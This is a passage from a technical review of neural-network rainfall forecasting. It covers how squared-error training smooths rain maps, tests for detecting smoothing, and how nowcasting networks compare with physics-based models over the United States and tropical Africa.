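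Adjusting the loss changes the network's forecast, but the forecast is still a single value. Many developers train on the logarithm of rain so that the heaviest amounts don't dominate. In the example, the mean of ln(1 + rain) is 1.11, which converts back to a forecast of only 2 mm. Meignin, Mallet and Viltard (2026), in *Generative and deterministic deep learning models comparison for fine-scale precipitation retrievals*, found that a log transform made a U-Net trained on squared error worse at heavy rain. Some nowcasts use focal losses, which put more weight on cases that are hard to forecast, and other losses put more weight on heavy rain. Tripling the weight of the wet outcome in the example raises the forecast to 22.5 mm on every such day, wet or dry, so the frequency bias at 20 mm becomes 3.3. Most rain networks still use plain squared error, according to *Stop using root-mean-square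 error as a precipitation target!* (2025).

Real weather maps mix predictable and unpredictable patterns, so *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) splits the squared error by wavelength. As with whole maps, the error at each wavelength is lowest when the forecast amplitude, as a fraction of the real one, equals the correlation between the forecast and the real pattern. Power, the variance at a given wavelength, is the square of amplitude, so at a correlation of 0.5 the best forecast has only 25% of the real power. The paper tracks amplitude and correlation while a coarse version of GraphCast learns to forecast temperature. For patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km, the network quickly smoothed its forecasts to match the low correlation, then sharpened them again as the correlation rose.

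Short wavelengths lose most because a given position error matters more for them. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, give the squared error of a wave with amplitude A and wavelength λ, displaced by a distance d, as

A² · [1 − cos(2πd/λ)]

Omitting a wave of amplitude A from the forecast gives a mean squared error of A²/2. Misplacing it by a distance d gives a larger error once d exceeds one sixth of the wavelength. For rain bands 300 km apart, a network therefore gets a lower error by omitting the bands than by placing them more than 50 km off.

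### What else smooths the map

Smoothing usually grows with lead time because storm positions become less certain. Garg and colleagues ran ten AI models from ERA5 starting states on 30 dates and compared the forecasts' power at each wavelength with ERA5's. At one day the two were close at nearly all wavelengths. By day 5 the models trained on squared error had lost about half the power at wavelengths near 500 km, and by day 15 they had lost about half at wavelengths of about 1,300 km. These figures are for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which is a much smoother field than rain, so they probably understate the problem for rain.

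Smoothing can also build up from one forecast step to the next. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) compared networks that forecast satellite cloud images with the physics-based model MPAS. Between one and three hours ahead, the networks lost more and more detail, mainly at scales below 100 km, while the detail in MPAS hardly changed. Subich and colleagues found that extending training from single 6-hour steps to 72-hour sequences also made forecasts smoother at longer lead times.

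In *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net* (2026), the U-Net's maps already lacked some short-wavelength power, or fine detail, 8 minutes ahead, and the shortfall kept growing out to 85 minutes ahead. Optical flow, which only moves the current radar echoes along, generally kept more fine detail.

Smoothing can occur even with no lead time. Meignin and colleagues estimated rain over France from infrared satellite images taken at nearly the same moment. These images show the tops of clouds, which are only loosely related to the rain underneath. Their resolution is also coarse, about 6 km over France, while the output grid was 1 km. The U-Nets and transformers that gave a single answer all underestimated extreme rain.

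If a U-Net's inputs are coarse humidity and wind fields, pooling can add to the smoothing, because the inputs contain no sharp rain edges for the skip connections to pass to the decoder.

Training data can be smooth as well. Over West Africa, ERA5 rain has 22% of the power of IMERG rain at a wavelength of 100 km and 3% at 50 km (Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta, 2026, *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG*). Even a network that reproduced ERA5 rain perfectly would look badly smoothed compared with IMERG.

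### Four tests for smoothing

The tests run from the simplest, which often needs only published scores, to those that need the forecast maps.

| Test | Result when a network smooths | Other causes of a similar result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias by threshold | near or above 1 for light rain, far below 1 for heavy rain | a coarse grid; a general dry bias |
| Quantile-quantile plot | the curve bends below the diagonal at high amounts | a coarse grid; gauge readings set against box averages |
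| Power spectrum | power falls away at short wavelengths, more so at longer lead times | a coarse grid; interpolation; an ensemble mean |
| Area of light and heavy rain | light area about right or too large; heavy area too small, in a few large patches | a coarse grid |

Frequency bias has to be checked at several thresholds, because a single value can hide the pattern. *Beyond MSE* (van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon, 2026) trained the same small U-Net with different losses on Dutch radar maps to forecast rain over the next hour. The biases below are calculated from the paper's detection and false-alarm rates, and are approximate because those rates are averages over lead times.

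| Training aim | Bias at 0.5 mm/h | Bias at 10 mm/h | Bias at 20 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Absolute error | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 90th percentile | 1.73 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

When trained to minimize squared error, the U-Net forecast light rain too often and rain above 10 mm/h less than a third as often as it occurred. With absolute error, it got the frequency of light rain right but still missed most of the heavy rain. Its 90th-percentile output, an estimate of the amount that rain should exceed only one time in ten, passed the heavy-rain thresholds about twice as often as the observations did. The U-Net could therefore produce heavy rain, and how much it forecast depended on its training objective. The study included only cases in which rain covered at least half the map at the end of the hour, so the biases may differ in scattered showers.

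A quantile-quantile plot shows whether the network has changed the shape of the rain distribution or only scaled it down. The forecast and observed amounts are sorted separately, and values of equal rank are plotted against each other, with the forecast on the vertical axis. If a network halves every amount, the points lie on a straight line below the diagonal. If it smooths the rain, they typically start on or above the diagonal and bend below it at high amounts. For a network trained on absolute error, the points may stay below the diagonal throughout, because this training pushes forecasts toward the median, which is low when most of the distribution is dry.

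The plot doesn't account for location, so a forecast with the right amounts in the wrong places looks perfect. Quantile mapping, which adjusts forecast amounts to match the observed distribution, can also bring the points close to the diagonal without restoring much of the lost detail.

A power spectrum shows how much fine detail a rain map contains by splitting the map into waves and calculating the variance, or power, at each wavelength. Dividing the forecast's power by the observed power gives a ratio that stays near 1 at long wavelengths and drops at short ones if the network smooths. Subich and colleagues define a model's effective resolution as the wavelength at which it has lost 25% of its power. For GraphCast forecasts five days ahead, with all variables combined, that was about 1,250 km, compared with a grid spacing of about 28 km.

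In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) compare rain from two networks at wavelengths of about 220 to 400 km. Their older network, trained on squared error, kept 36% of the power in its training data, while the new one, trained on CRPS plus a term for the spectrum, kept 86%.

High power at short wavelengths doesn't prove that a forecast is good. *IRENE* (2026) includes a nowcasting model for Italy, trained as a generative adversarial network, whose forecasts gained fine-scale power with lead time until they had too much. In *SwAIther-Precip* (2026), a network that added kilometre-scale detail to uncorrected AIFS rain over Switzerland produced 1.7 to 1.9 times the observed power at small scales. The network had added fine texture to widespread light rain, and the log transform in the analysis exaggerated the excess.

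Averaging an ensemble's members also removes detail, even if each member is sharp. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) plots the rain spectra of ECMWF's two ensembles from their means, so those curves can't show whether individual members are smooth.

The area test is closest to what a forecaster sees on a map. It compares the forecast with the observations by the area where rain exceeds a light threshold, such as 1 mm a day, and a heavy one, such as 20 mm. Counting the separate patches of heavy rain also helps, because smoothing tends to merge many small storms into a few broad areas. A forecast can have the right total area of heavy rain but the wrong number of patches.

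### Telling a smoothing network from a coarse grid

A coarse grid can affect all four tests even when no neural network is involved. For example, if one 0.1-degree cell has 40 mm of rain and the 24 cells around it are dry, averaging over the 5 by 5 box gives 1.6 mm in every cell. The area above 1 mm grows 25-fold, and no area remains above 20 mm.

The most direct check is to average the observations onto the forecast's grid and repeat the tests. Any shortfall that remains comes from the forecast itself. Comparing the network with its own training data, as McGibbon and colleagues did, shows whether missing detail was lost in training or was never in the data. Smoothing by a network also normally grows with lead time, while the effect of the grid stays the same. Physics-based models need the same checks, because their numerical damping and approximations also make their effective resolution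 coarser than their grid.

Regridding mistakes can distort all of these results. *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* reports that a faulty regridding step in an earlier version of its analysis roughly halved IMERG's rain, which made GraphCast appear about 5 mm a day too wet over the core monsoon zone. After the correction, GraphCast was 0.7 to 1.2 mm a day too dry. It also had too few heavy events, and the day-to-day variance of its regional rain was about 63% of IMERG's. Both findings are consistent with smoothing.

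### The West African downscaling study

Sagna and colleagues provide a detailed case of U-Nets smoothing rain. They gave the networks ERA5's humidity, temperature, wind and pressure-level heights for a day and trained them to produce IMERG's rain map for the same day, on a finer grid. Training covered the rainy seasons of 2000–2018, and the test used 612 days from 2021–2024. The study did not compare forecasts, and its results show what a U-Net does with analysed weather, before any forecast error enters.

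| | ERA5 rain | U-Net | One member of the generative ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells and days above 20 mm (IMERG: 6.2%) | 3.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| 99th percentile relative to IMERG | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| Power at 300 km relative to IMERG | 70% | 3–4% | 105% |
| Power at 100 km relative to IMERG | 22% | under 0.2% | 109% |
| Root-mean-square error (mm a day) | 10.7 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Correlation with IMERG | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

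The U-Net failed all four tests. Its rain covered almost the right area at 1 mm, 32.6% against 33.0%, but its frequency bias fell to about 0.66 at 20 mm and 0.36 at 50 mm. Overall, it produced about a fifth too little rain. A second U-Net, which also received ERA5's rain as input, produced two areas of heavy rain on a typical day, with a median size of 514 grid cells, while IMERG had 101 areas with a median size of three.

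Like the U-Net's rain, the physics-based rain in ERA5 exceeds 1 mm too often and 20 mm too rarely, and it lacks fine detail. The two fall equally short at 20 mm, so checking only that threshold would not distinguish them. But ERA5 exceeds 100 mm a day 1.4 times as often as IMERG, while the U-Net almost never does. ERA5's spectral power also falls away at much shorter wavelengths than the U-Net's.

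The dryness comes from the loss. Sagna and colleagues used absolute error plus an extra penalty for forecasting too little rain, which is largest when the observed rain is extreme for its location. The penalty can at most double the loss for missing heavy rain. In the example with a 30% chance of 40 mm, the best single forecast is still zero, because forecasting 40 mm gives a lower expected loss only when the chance of rain exceeds about one third.

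The U-Net's forecasts were informative despite the smoothing. Its rain correlated better with IMERG than ERA5's did, and its FSS at 20 mm was higher, at 0.50 against 0.41. Above 40 mm, 53% of its forecasts were false alarms, compared with 71% for ERA5. The U-Net located heavy rain better than ERA5 but forecast amounts that were too low.

The researchers added a generative adversarial network to restore the missing detail. Its generator takes the finished U-Net forecast, the weather fields and random noise, and produces a new rain map. Its critic learns to tell these maps from real ones, and the generator trains to make that harder. The generator's loss still includes squared error, but only on the average of eight generated maps, so storms can appear in different places from map to map.

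Ten such maps for each day form an ensemble. Its spread-skill ratio, the spread of the members divided by the error of their mean, was 0.92, where 1 is ideal. For averages over 2-degree boxes the ratio was 0.76, so the ensemble was too confident about rain over larger areas. Each member had about the right number of heavy-rain patches, 96 a day, but often in the wrong places, which explains its high error and low correlation. The ensemble's CRPS was 25% lower than that of the U-Net it builds on, partly because the U-Net's single forecast was not converted to probabilities with a method such as EasyUQ.

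The generator is also a U-Net, with about a quarter of the original's parameters, so pooling and skip connections don't prevent a U-Net from producing realistic small storms. At 300 km, the original U-Net kept only 3–4% of the observed power, and so did DeepESD, a network without pooling or skip connections that the researchers trained with the same loss function. The main causes therefore seem to be the loss function and the limited information in the inputs, although the generator differs from the original U-Net in its noise input as well as its loss function.

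Subich and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss more cleanly by continuing to train GraphCast with the same architecture and kind of data, but with a loss that scores the strength of patterns separately from their position. The smoothing at five days largely disappeared, and they put the new effective resolution at 160 km. This is the scale where long forecasts begin to show too much power, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 1,250 km. Garg and colleagues found a similar result across ten models. Those trained on squared error lost fine detail and those trained on CRPS kept it, but the models also differ in data and training procedure.

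Architecture still has some effect at short wavelengths. At 100 km, DeepESD kept 2% of the observed power, while the U-Nets in the West African study kept less than 0.2%.

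## Forecasts for the next few hours

Smoothing harms a network's forecasts least in the first hour or two, because the latest rain image still shows where most of the rain will be. The image quickly becomes less informative. In *Global Precipitation Nowcasting of Integrated Multi-satellitE Retrievals for GPM* (Rahimi, Ravirathinam and colleagues, 2023), the correlation between two IMERG maps fell by a little over a quarter for each hour between them, to about 0.1 after six hours.

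A global physics-based model is least reliable in the first few hours, because it is still in spin-up, forming storms that were missing from its starting state, and because its forecasts reach users late. In *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting*, Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues (2025) allow for a delay of about six hours for HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single run. With that delay, the newest run available at noon started at 6 a.m., so its forecast for 1 p.m. has a lead time of seven hours.

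Persistence, which leaves the latest rain map unchanged, can beat a physics-based model at first. In the test by Rahimi and colleagues, persistence had a CSI of 0.54 at 30 minutes for rain above 1 mm/h, while the US global physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), scored about 0.3. A network could therefore beat GFS at 30 minutes without having learned anything about how rain develops, so persistence is the better baseline.

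### The GENESIS study

Rahimi and colleagues built GENESIS, a U-Net with recurrent cells, which process maps in order and carry information from each one to the next. This helps the network follow how rain moves and grows. GENESIS takes as input the last six hours of IMERG maps, along with GFS forecasts of near-surface wind and total moisture in the air column, and forecasts rain at 30-minute intervals for the next four hours. It also uses recurrent cells in its skip connections to project detail from past maps eight half-hour steps ahead, so the upsampling half of the network receives a forecast of that detail instead of the past detail an ordinary U-Net would pass on.

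The researchers trained the network on data from April 2020 to March 2022 and tested it on 15,000 samples from April 2022 to March 2023. One version minimised squared error. The other used focal loss, which treats the forecast as a choice between classes. The researchers sorted rain rates into ten classes, from below 0.1 mm/h to above 32 mm/h, and the network gives each class a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the class that occurred, the loss for that cell is

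FL = −α · (1 − p)² · ln p

The factor (1 − p)² shrinks the loss for cells that the network gets right. Leaving aside the weight α, a cell with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.001 and a cell with p = 0.1 has a loss of 1.87, nearly 1,800 times as much. Without the factor, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy and the ratio is only 22. Easy cells, most of them dry, therefore have much less influence on training. The weight α is larger for rarer classes, which pushes the network further towards heavy rain. Because of this weighting, the probabilities need recalibrating before anyone reads them as odds.

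| Threshold | GFS, at any lead time | Squared error, 30 min | Squared error, 4 h | Focal loss, 30 min | Focal loss, 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/h | about 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 4 mm/h | about 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 8 mm/h | about 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

These are CSI values, and the GFS figure at 8 mm/h is calculated from the paper's percentages. At 1 mm/h, the squared-error network led throughout. At 8 mm/h, its score fell to about 0.1 within three hours and matched that of GFS by four hours. The focal-loss version's score declined less, though the paper gives its four-hour score as 0.17 in one passage and 0.11 in another. Large, organised storms stay predictable for longer. For Hurricane Ian in September 2022, the focal-loss network had a CSI of 0.31 at 8 mm/h after four hours, against 0.12 for GFS.

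About two and a half hours ahead, the network trained with squared error had a precision of about 0.58 and a recall of about 0.35, which gives a frequency bias of roughly 0.6. The network trained with focal loss had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.50, for a bias close to 1. It caught more of the rain but also raised more false alarms, especially in light rain.

The CSI also overrates the squared-error network at 4 mm/h, where the network scored slightly higher than GFS. When Rahimi and colleagues compared the rainy fractions of 50 km windows at the same threshold, GFS had an FSS of 0.24 and the squared-error network about 0.16. The double penalty lowers the CSI of GFS much more than its FSS. Both forecasts were still poor, with an FSS far below the usual cutoff of 0.5. The focal-loss network's two-hour forecast scored 0.58 at that scale.

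### Land, ocean, tropics and mid-latitudes

The network's lead over GFS was largest where GFS is weakest. For rain above 0.5 mm/h one hour ahead, GFS had a CSI of 0.25 over land and 0.35 over the ocean, while the squared-error network had 0.63 and 0.70. Above 4 mm/h, GFS scored almost zero over land and the network scored 0.50. Small, short-lived storms bring much of the heavy rain over land and near the equator, and GFS often puts them in the wrong place. GFS does a little better in the mid-latitudes, where fronts and large cyclones organise the rain.

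| CSI above 4 mm/h | Tropics, 1 h | Tropics, 4 h | Mid-latitudes, 1 h | Mid-latitudes, 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | near 0 | near 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Squared error | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.32 | near 0 |
| Focal loss | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

GFS therefore overtook the squared-error network in the mid-latitudes within four hours, but not in the tropics. The focal-loss network stayed ahead in both.

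### How far to trust the GENESIS scores

This study uses IMERG both to train the network and to score the forecasts, which favours the network over GFS. Rahimi and colleagues call IMERG only a relative reference. GFS also had a coarser grid, 0.25 degrees against 0.1, and no statistical correction. The comparison between the two loss functions is more reliable, because both versions of the network were trained on the same data and scored against the same reference.

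GENESIS also depends on GFS, a physics-based forecast. Rahimi and colleagues retrained it without the GFS winds and moisture to measure how much those inputs help. At 1 mm/h, they raised the squared-error network's CSI by 8% at 30 minutes and by 24% at four hours. For rain above 8 mm/h at four hours, the focal-loss network's CSI was 0.02 without the GFS inputs and 0.11 with them, so most of its skill in heavy rain at that lead time came from GFS.

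Data delays would also prevent GENESIS from working as a real-time forecast. It uses IMERG Early, the fastest version of IMERG, which Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues expect to receive five to six hours after the observations, so a four-hour forecast would be for a time that had already passed.

### Radar U-Nets

Ground radar data arrive much sooner. *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net*, from July 2026, describes a network for Mumbai that uses the latest radar scan, including how fast the rain is moving towards or away from the radar, to forecast the radar echo in 7.5-minute steps up to 90 minutes ahead. Echo strength is measured in dBZ, a logarithmic unit. By a common conversion, 20 dBZ corresponds to about 0.6 mm/h of rain and 30 dBZ to nearly 3 mm/h.

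| Echo strength | CSI, 7.5 min | CSI, 90 min | Frequency bias, 7.5 min | Frequency bias, 90 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dBZ or more | 0.60 | 0.44 | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| 20 dBZ or more | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| 30 dBZ or more | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

At 90 minutes, the U-Net forecast about a quarter more area above 20 dBZ than the radar observed, but only half as much above 30 dBZ. Some of the area it forecast above 30 dBZ was in the wrong place, so it correctly forecast only about a quarter of the observed area above that threshold. The network was designed to prevent this. Its training loss weighted errors in the strongest echoes 2.5 times as heavily as errors in the weakest, and included terms for structure and for passing thresholds. The network also had a module that amplifies strong echoes. But it still produces a single map, which leaves it prone to smoothing.

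Persistence was more accurate than this U-Net at first. At 7.5 minutes, its root-mean-square error was 2.3 dBZ, against 3.4 for the network. The two were about level at half an hour, and by 85 minutes the network's error was lower, at 4.7 dBZ against 5.5. The developers did not compare the network with a physics-based model, so the test doesn't show at what lead time a physics-based model would catch up.

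### Stronger opponents: HRRR and HREF

GFS is a weak baseline over the United States, where forecasters also have the convection-allowing HRRR. *Machine Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting from Radar Images* (Agrawal, Barrington and colleagues, 2019) reports an early comparison with the HRRR, using a U-Net trained on an hour of radar images to predict whether rain one hour later would exceed 0.1, 1 or 2.5 mm/h. The U-Net beat persistence, optical flow and the HRRR's one-hour forecast at all three thresholds. The HRRR took more than an hour to produce that forecast, so users would have had only an older, less accurate one.

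From about five hours ahead, the HRRR consistently outperformed the U-Net, probably in part because the U-Net processed separate tiles 256 km wide. Rain moving at 50 km/h can travel from the edge of a tile to the middle in about two and a half hours, so for forecasts further ahead than that, the U-Net's input left out some of the approaching rain.

Google's later MetNet models use data from a much larger area. *MetNet (2020)* beat the HRRR for up to eight hours, although its maps became blurrier with lead time. *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (Espeholt, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes MetNet-2, which uses data from an area 2,048 km wide to forecast a square 512 km wide. Smaller input areas lowered its scores, and beyond five or six hours it needed an input area at least 1,536 km wide. Its inputs include radar, satellite images and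 612 variables from the HRRR's starting state, so it still relies on the HRRR's analysis but not on its simulation.

MetNet-2 had a higher CSI than the HRRR at every lead time up to 12 hours, for rain rates from 0.2 to 20 mm/h. It also had a better CRPS for hourly totals than the High Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF), which combines ten convection-allowing forecasts. But Espeholt and colleagues chose MetNet-2's probability cutoffs for yes-or-no forecasts to maximise the CSI, and the raw HRRR had no such tuning. They also trained a network to correct the HRRR's rain forecasts, which gives a fairer comparison. A third, hybrid network uses both the observations and the HRRR's forecasts.

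| CSI at 2 mm/h | About 2 h | About 6 h | About 10 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HRRR | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Corrected HRRR | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| MetNet-2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hybrid | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The corrected HRRR outperformed MetNet-2 after about seven hours. The hybrid matched MetNet-2 for the first three hours and then outperformed both, so the network still added information to the HRRR at 12 hours. Espeholt and colleagues ignored the HRRR's hour of computing time, which helped the HRRR. But their test hours came from the same three years as the training data, separated by gaps of only 12 hours. Some weather systems last longer than that, which may have helped all the networks.

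Global MetNet (2025) extends the approach to places without radar. Its inputs are satellite images and HRES forecasts, and its main training data is a rain dataset that combines measurements from a spaceborne radar and a microwave sensor. Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues tested it on a year of data, from June 2023 to May 2024, and accounted for the delay before each forecast becomes available. Measured against US radar, its CSI was higher than the HRRR's at every lead time up to 12 hours and every rain rate from 0.2 to 25 mm/h. In the tropics, it raised the CSI to about the level HRES reaches in the mid-latitudes, and often higher.

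The FSS results are less clear because the paper describes them inconsistently. It first reports that Global MetNet is ahead for every window size and lead time, but the next paragraph says the HRRR catches up by hour 12 in small windows and leads in windows 1 degree wide. The developers argue that small windows matter most for local warnings, but a forecaster responsible for a river basin 100 km across may care more about the wide ones. Global MetNet also forecasts heavy rain too often because its developers set the probability cutoffs to maximise the CSI, though they report that cutoffs chosen for a better frequency bias hardly lowered the CSI.

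### Very heavy rain

*Hybrid physics-AI outperforms numerical weather prediction for extreme precipitation nowcasting* (Das, Posch and colleagues, 2024) tested NowcastNet against the HRRR in 30 heavy-rain events in the Tennessee Valley. NowcastNet moves the current radar echoes along an estimated motion field, adjusts their strength, and uses a generative network to add fine detail. For rain above 16 mm/h, its median CSI was 0.30, compared with 0.04 for the HRRR. For the storm that flooded Waverly, Tennessee, in August 2021, the HRRR forecast about 100 mm of rain at a gauge that recorded about 430 mm.

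NowcastNet's advantage in heavy rain was clear only in the first hour. At two and three hours, its scores were barely above the worst possible, and the HRRR's were at the worst possible. By then, the HRRR had lower root-mean-square error and less bias, because NowcastNet forecast too much rain. The share of NowcastNet's heavy-rain forecasts that were false alarms rose from 62% to 97% over the three hours. At three hours, its maps still had a realistic amount of fine detail, but in the wrong places.

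Two features of the test probably exaggerate the HRRR's weakness. The researchers chose events for their severe impact, and forecasts are more likely to have missed floods that caused damage. They also scored the forecasts cell by cell on a 3 km grid, which exposes the HRRR to the double penalty, and did not report an FSS.

Newer generative models keep some skill for longer. *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes one forecast of the broad storm pattern and adds several random versions of the local detail. In the paper's tests on radar data from the United States, Europe and China, the retrained NowcastNet and two other methods had almost no skill at 64 mm/h after about three hours, while MW-Nowcast still had some at six. MW-Nowcast was as accurate at about six hours as NowcastNet was at three. The CSI in these tests counts a match within a window of 5 by 5 cells, about 10 km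 wide, so it is more lenient than the cell-by-cell scores from Tennessee. All the test cases came from periods of strong rain or severe storms, so the scores again leave out false alarms on quiet days.

### When physics catches up

For light and moderate rain over the United States, up to about 2 mm/h, a network with a wide input area outperforms the statistically corrected HRRR for about seven hours. A network with a small input area led for only about five hours, even against the raw HRRR. MetNet-2 and Global MetNet led the raw HRRR on the CSI for the full 12 hours, but part of that lead came from tuning. Outside the United States, users usually have only a global model, and the network's advantage can last longer. At 0.2 mm/h, a corrected HRES nearly matched Global MetNet by 12 hours.

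For heavy rain, deep-learning and physics-based forecasts can both become poor before the crossover. At 8 mm/h, the squared-error version of GENESIS fell to GFS's level at about four hours, when both had a CSI below 0.1. Above 16 mm/h, NowcastNet's lead over the HRRR was useful for about an hour. The crossover at 64 mm/h is unknown because Wang and colleagues did not include a physics-based model in their comparison.

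Some networks learn from a convection-allowing model instead of from radar. *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms (2026)* cites two that perform about as well as the models they learned from: WoFSCast, which imitates a US storm-forecasting system up to two hours ahead, and HRRRCast, which learned from HRRR analyses. Such networks are faster than the original models but are likely to share many of the same errors.

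All of these comparisons predate the RRFS, NOAA's newest model, so they don't directly show how long a network's forecasts stay more accurate than the RRFS's.

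## Forecasts for tropical Africa

Over the United States, a neural forecast has to beat the HRRR, a physics-based model. Physics-based forecasts are much weaker in tropical Africa, where for years the hardest baseline to beat was climatology, a forecast based only on past years' rain at the same place and time of year. A neural network can therefore beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast there and still be of little use, so a comparison also needs to include climatology.

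### Why physics-based models struggle

Climatology can serve as a full probability forecast. In *Skill of Global Raw and Postprocessed Ensemble Predictions of Rainfall over Northern Tropical Africa* (2018), Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues built one from the rain that fell on the same date, and on the two days either side of it, in each of the previous 30 years. They compared this 150-member ensemble with the ensembles of nine weather centres at 132 rain gauges over the monsoon seasons of 2007 to 2014. ECMWF's ensemble had a worse continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than climatology in all three regions and all eight seasons.

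| CRPS for one-day rain (mm) | Climatology | ECMWF ensemble, raw | ECMWF ensemble, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Sahel | 3.75 | 4.50 | 3.71 |
| East Sahel | 2.08 | 2.63 | 2.07 |
| Guinea Coast | 5.28 | 6.99 | 5.20 |

The raw ensemble predicted too much rain, and its spread was too narrow. On the Guinea Coast, 56% of the gauge readings were below all 52 forecasts, which should happen on about 2% of days at most. The correction in the last column, Bayesian model averaging, takes a weighted average of probability curves built around each member. It fixed the amounts, but the corrected forecasts were only about as good as climatology. Correction can't add information about which days will be wet, and the raw forecasts evidently contained little.

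Two years later, the same group studied the whole tropics, using satellite rain data for 2009 to 2017, in *Skill of Global Raw and Postprocessed Ensemble Predictions of Rainfall in the Tropics* (Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues, 2020). In Africa's equatorial climate zone, the raw ECMWF ensemble outperformed climatology in 19% of grid boxes and the corrected ensemble did so in 97%, but most of the corrected forecasts were barely better than climatology. In the arid parts of Australia, the raw forecasts outperformed climatology in every grid box.

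The convection scheme is the main suspected cause of physics-based models' errors in forecasting rain over tropical Africa. Much of the rain in the Sahel comes from mesoscale convective systems, large clusters of thunderstorms that often form long lines and travel westward. These systems tilt with height. Warm air rises at the front, while air cooled by the rain sinks behind it and spreads out, lifting more warm air ahead. A convection scheme that handles each column of air separately can't reproduce this structure, so the model's storms don't grow and travel as real ones do. The model's rain is too light and too widespread, and it often falls at the wrong time of day.

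Having few surface stations and weather balloons also contributes to the errors. But when a field campaign in 2006 greatly increased the number of balloon measurements over West Africa, the improvement in the forecasts was gone after 24 hours. Even the corrected forecasts were not clearly better than climatology when rain was added up over five days, which hides errors in timing. Both findings suggest that the errors come more from the models than from the data they start from.

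Rain in tropical Africa is partly predictable because storms and the easterly waves that favour them move west, so yesterday's rain to the east is a clue to today's. In *Statistical Forecasts for the Occurrence of Precipitation Outperform Global Models over Northern Tropical Africa* (2021), Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues used a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns rain at selected places on the previous two days into a probability of rain. It beat both climatology and the physics-based models in the summer monsoon. Since such a simple formula can do this, a neural network with more inputs has a reasonable chance of doing better.

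### The Ghana U-Net

Kalita and colleagues built their U-Net for an area of 7.3 by 5.6 degrees around Ghana, divided into 64 by 64 cells, each about 10 km across. The network takes 57 input maps for a single moment, either 12 or 18 hours before the 24-hour rain period starts. Of these, 55 come from ERA5 and include temperature, two measures of humidity and three components of wind at seven pressure levels, along with cloud cover, total water vapour and measures of how readily air will rise. The other two combine latitude with the time of year, because southern Ghana typically has two rainy seasons and the north has one. The inputs include the amount of rainwater in the air at three levels, but not rainfall.

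The network has three rounds of downsampling and three of upsampling, joined by skip connections. Kalita and colleagues trained it to minimise absolute error against IMERG's 24-hour totals, using 7,736 days from June 2000 onwards, and kept 55 days for testing. They compared it with ECMWF's 51-member ensemble from TIGGE, a public archive of ensemble forecasts. Their climatology uses IMERG rain from earlier years, within two days of the same calendar date.

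| | Mean absolute error (mm) | CRPS (mm) | Recall, 0.5 mm | Frequency bias, 0.5 mm | Recall, 10 mm | Frequency bias, 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 3.90 | 2.98 | 0.97 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| ECMWF | 3.92 | 3.94 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| U-Net, 18 hours | 3.81 | 2.71 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| U-Net, 12 hours | 3.74 | 2.72 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.69 | 3.01 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

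The frequency biases are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, which are averages over cells. At 0.5 mm, ECMWF predicted 88% of rainy days and the 18-hour U-Net 61%, but ECMWF forecast rain almost twice as often as it fell, and about half of its rain forecasts were false alarms. At 10 mm, the U-Net did clearly better, predicting 21% of heavy-rain days compared with ECMWF's 8%, but it still missed about four in five.

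The errors in individual cells show the same tendency. ECMWF forecast at least 1 mm too much rain in 34% of cases, against 19% for the U-Net. It forecast at least 1 mm too little in 19% of cases, against 21% for the U-Net. The U-Net was within 0.1 mm of IMERG in 43% of cases and ECMWF in 25%. Many of these close matches were probably on dry days, when a network trained on absolute error does well.

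Kalita and colleagues switched off inputs to the 12-hour network to find small sets that kept its forecasts close to IMERG. A map combining latitude with the season ranked as the most important input. Humidity near the ground, total water vapour, wind at about 9 km and measures of instability also ranked highly. Part of the network's skill therefore comes from climatology, though the weather inputs evidently add to it.

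### What the Ghana comparison can support

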